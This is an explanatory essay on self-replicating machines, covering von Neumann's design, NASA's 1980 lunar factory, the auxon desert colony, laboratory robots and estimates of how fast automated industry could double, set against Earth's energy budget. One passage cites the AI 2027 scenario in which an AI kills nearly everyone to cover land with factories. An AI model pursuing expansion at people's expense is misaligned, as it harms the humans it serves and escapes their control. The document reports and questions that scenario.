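# Self-replicating machines and the risk that they consume energy and materials at planetary scale

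## What are self-replicating machines, and why might they use up a planet's resources?

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a system of machines, that makes working copies of itself from parts or raw materials. Bacteria, plants and animals do the equivalent, but nobody has yet built a machine that can do it starting from ore and sunlight. *Self-Reproducing Machines* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the idea to the late 1600s, when philosophers were debating René Descartes's view that animals are machines, and opponents objected that no machine could have young. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of such machines in the late 1940s. Later writers have proposed using them to desalinate sea water, collect solar energy and mine asteroids.

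Self-replicating machines are economically appealing because a buyer pays for one and ends up with thousands. But each copy uses matter, energy and space, and a planet has a limited amount of each. Some writers therefore see machines that multiply without limit as a danger to human survival, even if nobody designed them to do harm.

### Single machines, factories and programs

The simplest case is a robot that assembles a copy of itself from finished parts. It copies itself only in a narrow sense, since somebody else has made the motors, bearings and chips. A factory system could replicate as a whole even though no single machine in it copies itself. For example, a large enough collection of mining trucks, smelters, lathes and chip plants could together make another of everything in the collection.

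Human industry already replicates itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote the engineer George Friedman's remark that the factories of the United States, taken together, can plainly produce more of their own kind, "or where else did they come from?" They count such an economy as self-replicating even when people run it. By that definition, the resource argument is about a familiar kind of system that would grow much faster and without human workers.

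Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves for decades, but they need no new matter because each copy only changes the contents of existing memory. Taylor and Dorin's chapter *More Recent Developments* describes Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Small programs in Tierra competed for memory and processor time, and the less successful ones died out because both were scarce. A worm could in principle spread to every vulnerable computer on Earth without adding to the number of computers. Software could consume a planet only by directing machines that dig, smelt and build, so from here on "self-replicating machine" means the hardware.

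How much of the copying process a self-replicating machine must carry out itself depends on its surroundings. Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything that the environment has to provide, from energy and prefabricated parts to tools and information. A machine can be simple if its frame provides most of what it needs. A machine that has only rock and daylight must do far more itself, and this is the kind that could spread across a planet.

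### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could, in principle, make another as complicated as itself. Experience suggested it couldn't, because a machine tool is normally more complicated than the things it makes, so a line of machines building machines ought to get simpler with each generation. There was also a logical problem. If a machine has to contain a complete plan of itself, the plan must include a copy of the plan, which must include another copy, and so on without end.

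His design has three working units and a set of instructions, set out here as in Freitas and Merkle:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine X when it receives a description of X, written φ(X);
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on and off in the right order;
- the description φ(A + B + C), which covers the three units but not itself.

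Replication takes three steps. The controller first starts the copier, which makes a second copy of the description. It then starts the constructor, which follows the description to build a new A, B and C out of parts from the surroundings. Finally, the controller attaches the spare description to the new machine and releases it, so there are now two complete systems, each (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The machine avoids the endless regress by using the same description in two ways, as instructions for the constructor to follow and as a string of marks for the copier to duplicate.

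*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) summarizes the scheme as (M, d) → (M, d), where M is the machine and d is its description. That is, a machine that receives its own description produces itself and the description. The paper then seeks a definition of self-replication based on how information moves within the system, since older definitions depend on details of implementation. Defining self-replication was already a problem for von Neumann, who noticed that a growing crystal also makes more of itself and wanted a definition that excluded crystals.

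Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, do roughly the work of A, and the enzyme DNA polymerase does roughly the work of B. DNA is the description, which the cell both reads and copies.

An extension of the design matters as much to the question of resources as the design itself. If the instructions also describe another device, D, the system builds a D along with a copy of itself. D can be anything the constructor is able to make, such as a solar panel, so the replicator is a general factory that can also enlarge itself.

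Von Neumann's proof addressed the logic of self-replication and left the engineering aside. Taylor and Dorin point out in *From Idea to Reality* that his work did not deal with fuel or energy and that his machine could not repair itself. In his first sketch, the parts floated about, ready for use. In the version he worked out in detail, a pattern on a grid of squares, new parts appeared without using any raw material, whereas a real machine has to make its parts from materials in the ground.

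### Seed and closure

A *seed* is the first set of machines from which a replicating system grows. It may be a single device or a cargo of hundreds of tonnes, and people have to build it by conventional means. How the system grows after that depends on its *closure*, the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply itself.

A system has matter closure if it can obtain, refine, shape and assemble everything in its own structure. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right forms, to do that work. It has full information closure if it can command and control itself without relying on human operators or a distant computer. A system with all three still takes in ore and sunlight and releases waste and heat, but it manages those flows itself.

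Closure is hard to reach because any machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which the factory must also make. A team that designed a lunar factory for NASA in 1980 asked of each part whether the factory could make it, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. If any answer was no, the team had to add another machine and ask the same questions about its parts. Henry Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of its cars on site, but a plant that can make a whole car may still be unable to make its own furnaces and presses.

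Several studies of manufacturing in space, which Freitas and Merkle review, concluded that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable for particular products. Engineers call the parts that a system cannot make for itself "vitamin parts", by analogy with vitamin C, which people must get from food. Microchips are at the top of most lists of these parts, because making a few ounces of them takes many tonnes of equipment. At 96 percent closure, a builder on the Moon would have to bring only 4 percent of the mass from Earth.

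That is a large saving for a lunar base, but the last 4 percent makes unlimited growth depend on outside supply. A system of 1,000 tonnes at 96 percent closure needs 40 tonnes of outside parts to double. The next doubling takes 80 tonnes, the one after it 160, and the eleventh about 41,000. The supplier has to grow as fast as the replicator, and whoever controls the supply can stop the growth.

### The arithmetic of doubling

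The *doubling time* is the time a growing system takes to become twice as large. If it stays constant, the size after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the size of the seed and T is the doubling time. For a steady growth rate r, T is about 0.69 divided by r. At the 1.7 percent by which the world's energy supply grew in 2025, a doubling takes about 41 years.

Suppose a seed runs on one megawatt of power and doubles every year. After ten years the system uses 1,024 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and after twenty years it uses about a million megawatts, or one terawatt. Most of the growth comes late. A system that covers one percent of the available ground needs fewer than seven more doublings to cover all of it.

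Some organisms double much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which can double in under ten minutes. One such bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If its descendants kept doubling every ten minutes, they would outweigh the Earth within a day. They run out of food long before that, so a fast doubling time alone is weak evidence of how far growth will go.

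Freitas and Merkle list the conditions under which exponential growth can continue. The replicators need abundant matter, energy and information. They must be able to get rid of waste, including heat, without hindering further copying. Their position and ability to move must not limit copying either. They must also not wear out or be destroyed too quickly, since a machine that fails as soon as it has made one copy adds nothing to the total.

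A colony on the ground first stops growing exponentially because the machines in the middle run out of room to build. If square factories on an ore field each build copies on free plots next door, those in the middle will have neighbours on every side within a few rounds, and only those at the edge can still add to the colony. The edge of a disc lengthens in proportion to its radius, while its area grows with the square of the radius. If the edge of a disc-shaped colony advances at a steady pace, the colony's area therefore grows with the square of time and no longer doubles at regular intervals.

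For one layout of square units, Freitas and Merkle give the number of factories after n rounds as 2n² − 6n + 8. This matches unhindered doubling at the third and fourth rounds, with 8 and 16 factories, but then falls behind. After ten rounds the colony has 148 factories, compared with 1,024 from doubling, and after twenty it has 688, compared with more than a million.

The bend comes later if the builders plant many seeds far apart, or if the machines can carry their copies to new ground. Eventually the colonies meet and the free space or ore runs short. Population biologists describe this with the logistic equation,

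dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

in which R is the unhindered growth rate and K is the largest number that the environment can support. While N is small the last factor is close to one, and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K the factor falls towards zero and the curve flattens into an S. Slower growth is not necessarily harmless growth: a colony whose edge advanced one kilometre a day, over land and sea alike, would meet itself on the far side of the Earth in about 55 years. What matters in the end is K, and for a system that runs on sunlight the Earth's energy budget sets an upper bound on it.

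### The Earth's energy budget

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries about 1,361.5 watts through each square metre facing it, according to UNLV's *Earth's energy budget*. The planet receives as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, which has an area of about 127 million square kilometres, so the total is about 174 petawatts, or 174 thousand trillion watts. The globe has four times the disc's surface area, so the average over the whole globe, including the night side, is about 340 watts per square metre.

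Clouds, air and ground reflect part of this sunlight back to space. BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*, a Harvard database entry, gives the reflected share as about 31 percent and the absorbed remainder as 120 petawatts. Averaged over day and night and all seasons, land receives about 184 watts per square metre, or some 27 petawatts across its 149 million square kilometres.

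Human energy use is tiny compared with these flows. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts. Fossil fuels provided 86 percent of it. The total counts the energy in fuel before it is burned, and about two-thirds of the energy is lost as heat, so an economy that ran on solar electricity could do the same work with fewer terawatts. Demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, doubling about every 29 years.

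The table sets these flows beside the one-megawatt seed.

| Flow of energy | Power | Multiple of present human use | Doublings from a one-megawatt seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 terawatts | 1 | 24 |
| Sunlight that reaches the land | 27 petawatts | about 1,400 | 35 |
| Sunlight that the whole Earth absorbs | 120 petawatts | about 6,300 | 37 |
| Sunlight that the Earth intercepts | 174 petawatts | about 9,200 | 37 |

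With a doubling time of one year, the system would overtake the whole human economy in its twenty-fifth year and would need as much power as all the sunlight on land about ten years later. With a doubling time of a month, the process would take about three years, and at the pace of the past 75 years it would take more than a thousand years. These calculations cover only power and ignore the metal the machines would need, the losses in solar panels and the edge effect. Still, they show why people who accept short doubling times regard the size of the planet as a weak safeguard. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so machines that could build in space would have far more energy available.

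### The argument in five premises

Taylor and Dorin's chapter *The Next Evolution* warns that self-replicating machines able to evolve could form their own ecosystem and deprive ours of matter, energy and living space. Other versions of this worry involve no evolution and start with an artificial intelligence that pursues industrial growth. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues present as one of many possible futures, such a system kills nearly everyone because people stand in the way of "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, quotes that passage and objects that such stories spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the physical part.

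The physical part is the subject here. In *AI 2027* the killing is deliberate and clears the way for the factories. The resource argument needs no such attack, because the expansion itself would make the Earth uninhabitable. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Machines can copy themselves from raw materials without people.
2. Such machines can double quickly.
3. There is enough energy and material for many doublings.
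4. Growth on that scale destroys what people need in order to live, such as farmland, a tolerable climate and sunlight.
5. Someone or something would let the growth go that far.

If all five are true, people do not survive unless they stop the growth in time.

The first premise requires nearly complete closure, including chips and control, because a system that still needs human suppliers stops when they do. "Quickly" in the second premise means faster than humans could respond. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The third premise concerns the supply of sunlight and metals and the energy needed to make solar panels. The fourth depends on how much land the machines would cover and how much heat and shade they would produce. The fifth is about choice, so engineering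 cannot settle it. Microscopic replicators that feed on living matter would face different physical limits and need separate treatment.

The sections that follow test the premises in turn, beginning with the machines that people have so far designed and built.

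## Has anyone designed or built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials?

Physicists and engineers have been designing machines that could copy themselves from raw materials since 1970, and some designs specify the size of the furnaces and the width of the tracks. Nobody has built one. The robots that laboratories have built can copy themselves only from prefabricated parts, which often already contain motors, batteries and chips.

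### Dyson's rock-eating machine

In a 1970 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a desert machine that would build copies of itself out of rock. It would extract silicon and aluminium from whatever rocks were around it, take the little water it needed from the air, and run on sunlight. It would produce electricity and the transmission lines to carry it away. Dyson supposed that one machine's descendants could easily generate a hundred times the power output of the United States at that time, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint.

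Dyson wanted to make solar power cheaper. Sunlight was plentiful and clean, he reasoned, but people made little use of it because the equipment cost too much. With a machine that builds more of itself, the buyer needs only a prototype, land and sunshine, and "the rest comes free".

In Dyson's story, a law lets the machines multiply only if each one stores a record of the original landscape and is programmed to restore it if the site falls out of use. In the version that Bass retells in *Robot, Build Thyself*, a separate colony of "rock restorers" repairs the land with the rock eaters' surplus power. Dyson also imagined an industrial kit for developing countries, an "egg" that would grow within a few years into a complete set of basic industries. The seller would honour its guarantee only if the buyer kept people out of the construction area while the system grew.

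Even in this optimistic story, people have to give up the ground for years, and the clean-up depends on the machines still following their program after their owner has lost interest in them. Dyson offered this as a thought experiment. Ten more years passed before anyone at NASA estimated what such a machine would weigh.

### The lunar factory of 1980

Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, took up Dyson's idea in a 1979 speech as a way to industrialise space at a manageable price. A NASA working group had just compared two ways of making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, enough for 500 gigawatts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, but that the same mass of machinery would take less than 20 years if it first made copies of itself.

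In the summer of 1980, four members of a NASA study broke away from their team to design a factory that could copy itself from raw materials. They published their work as a chapter of NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Their most detailed design starts from a seed of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon.

After the landing, mining robots level the site. Five paving robots then melt lunar soil with focused sunlight and cast it into slabs, which form a round platform 120 metres across. The mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the platform and haul it to a chemical plant, where hydrofluoric acid helps separate the metals and other elements. Casting machines and lasers turn these into parts, which assembly robots build into machines. Waste goes back into the inner edge of the pit, where it becomes new ground to build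 on. A roof of solar cells, three or four metres up, powers the factory and spreads outwards with it.

| Item | The team's estimate |
|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tonnes (the components add up to between 63 and 146) |
| Time to make another 100 tonnes of itself | one working year |
| Power needed | 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts |
| Chemical plant | 15 to 76 tonnes, using most of the power |
| Solar roof | 22 tonnes |
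| Memory needed to describe the factory | 272 gigabits, or 34 gigabytes |

The replication time in the table is an assumption. The team picked a year as a reasonable target and then estimated the machinery and power needed to meet it. Each "working year" in the team's growth table takes two calendar years, presumably because the Moon's surface is dark half the time. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who summarised the design in a conference paper, call the component figures crude estimates and the whole design a proof of principle.

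The electronics are the weakest part of the estimate. The team provisionally allowed three tonnes for the equipment to make them, and the lower total for the seed's mass excludes that equipment. The memory requirement is now easy to meet, since an ordinary phone holds more than 34 gigabytes.

Published growth figures for the factory depend heavily on whether the copies work separately or together. If each factory builds its own replica, the number doubles every working year, and after ten working years the output is about 51,000 tonnes a year. The better-known figure of a million tonnes comes from assuming that all the factories cooperate on each new one. N factories then need 1/N of a working year to build the next, and the total grows about 2.7-fold each working year. After 18 working years, the results of the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 280.

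### How much soil for a kilogram of machine?

The lunar team also worked out whether the Moon's soil contains the right elements. For each element n it calculated an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process per kilogram of finished machinery:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so machinery that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so if one percent of the machinery is copper, the factory has to process about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram it builds.

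The scarcest element that a design needs therefore determines the amount of digging. For the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, NASA put the ratio at 2,984. The lunar design used only 18 elements, which reduced the ratio to 45. In both cases, a ratio of 14 or less was enough for 90 percent of the mass, and the remaining few percent accounted for nearly all of the digging.

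These numbers show only that a factory built from common elements could find the chemical elements it needs in ordinary soil. Pure silicon and aluminium still need a great deal of processing to become a working computer. The team expected to bring microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments from Earth in the near term. Workshops in the late 1970s had considered lunar factories of 15 to 107 tonnes that were only partly self-replicating, meaning they did not have to make all their own parts. Freitas and Merkle report a doubling time of 90 days for these factories.

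The team proposed to approach full replication in four phases:

- **Phase A:** a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and loads its own program into the copy. The copy must then do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test.
- **Phase B:** the robot also assembles useful products.
- **Phase C:** people supply only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so the system must make every part, including the parts of its part-making machines.
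- **Phase D:** people supply nothing but ore and soil.

NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the programme. The phases are still a convenient scale for comparing later machines, because each phase involves less human help than the one before.

### Auxons: a colony that lives on dirt, air and sunlight

The most ambitious design for use on Earth dates from 1992, when the physicists Klaus Lackner of Los Alamos and Christopher Wendt of the University of Wisconsin were looking for a way to turn carbon dioxide from the air into solid rock. No one could have afforded to buy enough machinery, so they concluded that the machinery would have to build itself. They called their robots auxons, from the Greek word for "grow", and published the design in 1995.

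An auxon colony grows by using desert dirt, air and sunlight. According to Bass, diggers scrape about an inch of soil off the desert floor, and transporters carry it to electric ovens that separate it into metals, silicon and other materials. Production auxons shape these into machine parts and solar panels, and assembly auxons put everything in place. An inch of soil weighs roughly 40 kilograms per square metre. If 5 percent of it is iron, each square metre yields about 2 kilograms of iron for its share of panels, tracks and robots.

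According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots in the original paper are 10 to 30 centimetres long. There is about one for every ten square metres, so a colony of a million square kilometres would contain about 100 billion robots. They run on a raised ceramic grid that has a line of track every metre and supplies them with electricity. Kilns eight metres long stand among the tracks and make more track.

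#### The chemistry

Dirt consists mostly of oxides, so the main job is to pull the oxygen away from the metals. Aluminium smelters normally dissolve the oxide in cryolite, a fluorine compound that lowers the melting point. Fluorine is too rare in soil for a colony that has to find everything on the spot, so Lackner and Wendt used silicon and carbon to remove the oxygen instead. With iron as the example, the cycle in simplified form is:

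1. 2 FeO + Si → 2 Fe + SiO₂ (silicon takes the oxygen from the iron and becomes quartz)
2. SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO (carbon takes the oxygen from the quartz and frees the silicon)
3. 2 CO + 2 H₂ → 2 C + 2 H₂O (hydrogen recovers the carbon and forms water)
4. 2 H₂O → 2 H₂ + O₂ (electricity splits the water)

Together, the four reactions turn iron oxide into iron and oxygen. The silicon, carbon and hydrogen are recycled, so the colony needs no outside chemicals after the initial supply. The same silicon step yields sodium, potassium and magnesium, while aluminium needs carbon and higher temperatures. The full process has ten steps and handles the ten most common elements in desert topsoil.

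Individual reactions of this kind have worked in industry. Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, although the metal cost too much to sell. The process is difficult because some of the furnaces run at up to 2,300 °C. Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen was very likely to leak out of equipment at 1,800 °C, and Freitas and Merkle add that the leaked hydrogen could explode in the Earth's oxygen-rich air. They note that other designers preferred acid processes like the one in the lunar factory, which run cooler and leave fewer impurities. Silicon for solar cells and chips has to be far purer than silicon straight from a furnace.

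#### Growth, area and energy

Freitas and Merkle give the doubling time as three to six months. Bass uses six months and writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years, but those two figures are inconsistent. Ten years at that pace allows twenty doublings, which would turn a football field into about 5,600 square kilometres. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years. Covering it in ten years would require a doubling time of under four months.

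A single colony would also run into the edge effect described earlier. To double from one million to two million square kilometres in six months, a round colony would have to push its edge outwards by more than a kilometre a day, and much of the new equipment would have to travel hundreds of kilometres to reach the edge. Many separate colonies would avoid this problem for a while.

The energy figures are more plausible. Lackner and Wendt calculated that a million square kilometres of auxons, about 4 percent of North America, could produce 25 times the world's electricity output in the mid-1990s. That is roughly 37 terawatts, almost twice the rate at which the world now uses energy of all kinds. Each square metre would produce 37 watts, a fifth of the average sunlight on land. Good solar panels can now convert that share if they cover nearly all of the ground. Lackner and Wendt also considered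 a colony of ten million square kilometres, about 7 percent of the world's land, whose effects on the climate need a separate section.

The designers thought developing the system would cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. Each robot would follow simple rules to respond to its immediate surroundings, without a central computer, and the designers expected to lose some robots without noticing. To stop the colony, its owners would broadcast a radio signal that shut down the solar panels. Lackner accepted that some panels might not respond to the signal but expected most of the system to collapse anyway.

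Lackner and Wendt looked for anything that would make the idea impossible and found nothing, but they did not draw up blueprints. Freitas and Merkle point out that the paper never specifies what the auxons, furnaces, heat sensors and chip plant are made of. The design therefore closes the chemical cycle but doesn't show that the machines could make all their own parts. Lackner and Wendt hoped to start designing prototypes within months, but no colony followed.

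### What laboratories have built

A robot that assembles finished parts copies itself only in a narrow sense. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a measure of how narrow:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of the supplied parts

When the parts differ, the formula uses the most complex one. The score depends on whether complexity means the number of components, the energy needed to make something, or the length of the program that describes how to make it. Chirikjian roughly estimates scores in the tens or hundreds for the robots built so far and perhaps in the millions for a bacterium, which assembles itself from small molecules.

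The arrangement of the parts also matters, because a robot that takes parts from fixed slots has an easier job than one that must find them on the floor. Chirikjian measures the disorder as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible arrangement. A part that could lie in any of 1,000 equally likely positions has an entropy of about 10 bits, while a part in a known slot has an entropy of zero. Symmetrical parts make the job easier because there are fewer wrong ways to fit them together.

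#### LEGO robots

Chirikjian's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was among the first to build such machines. In the spring of 2002, students on a one-semester course there designed robots that could assemble copies of themselves from LEGO kits. Freitas and Merkle describe the four most distinctive, which worked in a walled arena of one square metre. One robot pushed its copy's parts against the wall to press them together. Another used a ramp and a tunnel, where a wedge in the ceiling forced a connector into place. A third put a wheel unit and a controller into a hinged cage. The fourth assembled a copy whose gripper or treads could start helping with the assembly before the copy was complete.

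Each copy consisted of only three to five prepared subsystems, including a complete controller. A person steered the robots by remote control. The students' rules rewarded them for using many simple parts instead of a few complicated ones, the same idea as the later formula. The laboratory went on to build robots that did the assembly without an operator, but people still made the components.

#### Modules that fold and walk

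The newest example comes from Columbia University. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a standard module from two hollow triangular frames with powered joints between them. Each module contains two servo motors, a battery, a microcontroller and neodymium magnets that let it dock with other modules. Three modules make a robot the team calls a trilobite, and five make one it calls a seal.

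To reproduce, the robot walks up to loose modules one at a time and picks them up with its magnets. The new modules fold into the same shape as the parent, and the two bodies then pull apart. The parent keeps all its original modules, so the team compares the process to budding. An operator at a laptop chose every step and turn the robot took while collecting modules, and judged by eye whether the magnets had connected.

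The team reports one success for each body shape. The offspring could move on command, but nobody has yet tested whether they can make copies of themselves, so the robots have not passed the lunar team's Fertility Test. If a module counts as one part, the degree of self-replication is three for the trilobite and five for the seal. The robot makes none of its own parts, and it depends on people for charged batteries and control. The experiment demonstrates docking, folding and separation, all of which a replicator made of modules would need, but it provides no evidence that a robot could make a motor.

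Zhang and colleagues also mention 2021 work on living machines that replicate, in which small clumps of frog cells swept loose cells together into new clumps. These clumps need less help from people than the Columbia robots, but the parts they gather are living cells, which are far more complicated than a magnet and a motor.

#### 3D printers

3D printers, by contrast, make parts but do not assemble them. The RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, publishes designs for printers that can print many of their own plastic parts, such as brackets and mounts. The owner buys the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and heated nozzle, and builds the new printer by hand.

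A printer of this kind does part of the work of Phase C, since it turns a simple feedstock into finished components. However, counting the printed parts overstates its self-sufficiency. The bought circuit board contains a microprocessor, and if the formula includes the effort of making that chip, the degree of self-replication is barely above one and would hardly change if the printer made a few more brackets.

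### Robots making robots in 2026

Industry has used robots to make robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would build other robots with only 100 people supervising. Freitas and Zachary reported that the company expected sales to quadruple within five years while the workforce doubled. Such a plant saves labour on machining and assembly, but it buys much of what it needs from other firms.

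Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate how many robots the world now makes:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
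| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. Unlike the growth of an auxon colony, this growth comes from people who invest in factories and buy the products. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which don't build anything. The number of humanoids is growing fast, but from a very small base. Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots could do little useful work.

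People also still do most of the building. Agility Robotics' factory in the United States makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and the company plans to employ 500 people there. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

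#### The shortage of precision gears

Precision gears would run short before any other component of a humanoid. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a compact set of gears that trades speed for force. The basic humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type alone would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any reducers.

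That is still 30 times the present output, and the limit can rise. Makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges. The shortage could slow a rapid expansion for some years, but it gives little reason to think robot numbers must stay low.

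#### Humanoids on the factory floor

Factory trials test whether robots could take over the work that people still do in such plants. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, an AI model for controlling robots, and described a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success.

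This is real factory work, but if each attempt independently has a 96 percent chance of success, the chance of a hundred successes in a row is under 2 percent. A factory without people would therefore need robots that detect and correct their own mistakes. A replicating system would also have to repair furnaces and set up machine tools, which is much harder than packing parts.

### Why chips, motors and bearings are the hardest parts

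Cheap and plentiful parts can still be very hard for a closed system to make, because it can't order them from a specialist and must contain the specialist's whole factory. The world produces tens of billions of bearings a year, and Denain and Rivière see no shortage of them for robots, but the lunar team still listed ball bearings among the things to bring from Earth.

A ball bearing needs hard steel and balls that are almost perfectly round and equal in size. Making them takes heat treatment, measuring instruments and grinding machines, which themselves contain bearings. Most bearings also need oil or a substitute lubricant. A well-equipped workshop can do all of this. Engineers learned long ago how to make accurate tools with less accurate ones, so a self-replicating system can maintain its precision from one generation to the next if it has the right equipment and enough time.

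Motors require more materials. A typical one has coils of insulated copper wire around a core of thin steel sheets, which are coated to reduce electrical losses. Many compact motors, including those in robot joints, also use permanent magnets made with neodymium, which is far less common than the elements auxons were meant to use. A designer can avoid the magnets and replace the copper with aluminium, but the motor will usually be heavier or less efficient. The robots then need more power and material, and the system takes longer to double.

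Chips are even harder to make. Their nanometre-scale features are about a thousand times finer than the tolerances of a precision gear, and workers make them in clean rooms with very pure chemicals and some of the most complex machines in existence. A simple controller could use much older and coarser technology, but making one would still require purified silicon, controlled doses of other elements, and a way to print and etch circuits. Chirikjian therefore counts the effort of building the chip factory as part of a chip's complexity. He recommends that designers of space factories send the computers and lasers from Earth and let the machines make the heavy structural parts. He also considers this safer than full closure.

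Nobody knows how small a fully closed system could be. In 1982 NASA left open the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy", and the question remains unanswered after the auxon design and the laboratory robots.

Human industry as a whole already replicates itself, though, so a self-replicating system may not need a compact seed. Robots could take over jobs in existing mines, chip plants and bearing factories one after another, until the economy could reproduce its machinery without human labour. The economy already has the equipment for every difficult part, but it lacks robots that can do all the work, and the trial at Mercedes-Benz covered only a small piece of that work. Such a system would begin at the size of a national or world economy, so its growth would depend on how quickly whole industries can expand.

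## How fast could a fully automated industry double in size?

Two studies estimate that a fully automated industry could double in size about once a year using existing production methods, whereas world energy use takes decades to double. Both studies assume that machines can do all the work people now do in mines, factories, power plants and construction, which would require a breakthrough nobody has yet made.

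### Why human labour limits growth

A workshop with one machinist gains little from a second lathe, because nobody is free to run it. Whole economies face the same limit. Companies can build more factories but not more people to staff them, so beyond a certain point extra machinery is a waste of money. Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

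Robots that could do a worker's job would remove this limit, because factories can make robots. A company could build a plant and the robots to run it, then use the output to build more of both. The robots would also be cheap compared with wages. A robot working around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work in a year, so if it cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

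However, the economy would take longer than six weeks to double, because robots can't make steel without furnaces, mines and power stations. The growth rate depends mainly on how long all this equipment takes to produce its own value in new equipment.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar use *industrial explosion* to mean very fast growth of physical production once machines replace human labour and build more machines. They divide this growth into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

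At first, people would still do the physical work, under AI direction. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double the average worker's output and that better planning would triple the average firm's output. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these factors give a 12-fold increase in physical output, which they round to tenfold. The gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

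Robots would then replace the manual workers, and robot factories would build more robots and more factories. Eventually the machines would become very small, because small things are quicker to build.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robot factories in two ways. The method they trust more compares the value of a factory's buildings and machines with the value it adds in a year. For American manufacturers, this ratio is about two, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running the factories day and night under better management could cut this to a year or less.

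Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing economy has to build new factories quickly instead of renting space in old ones, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

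Each result therefore depends on adjustments by a factor of two or more. The note gives the doubling time as "on the order of a year" in the main text and "on the order of a few years" in the appendix.

#### From a year to weeks or days

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times for each halving of their cost, and each halving doubles the growth rate. If costs halve after every three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Thirty doublings would turn 100,000 robots into about 100 trillion in roughly six years, and the last doubling would take less than a day.

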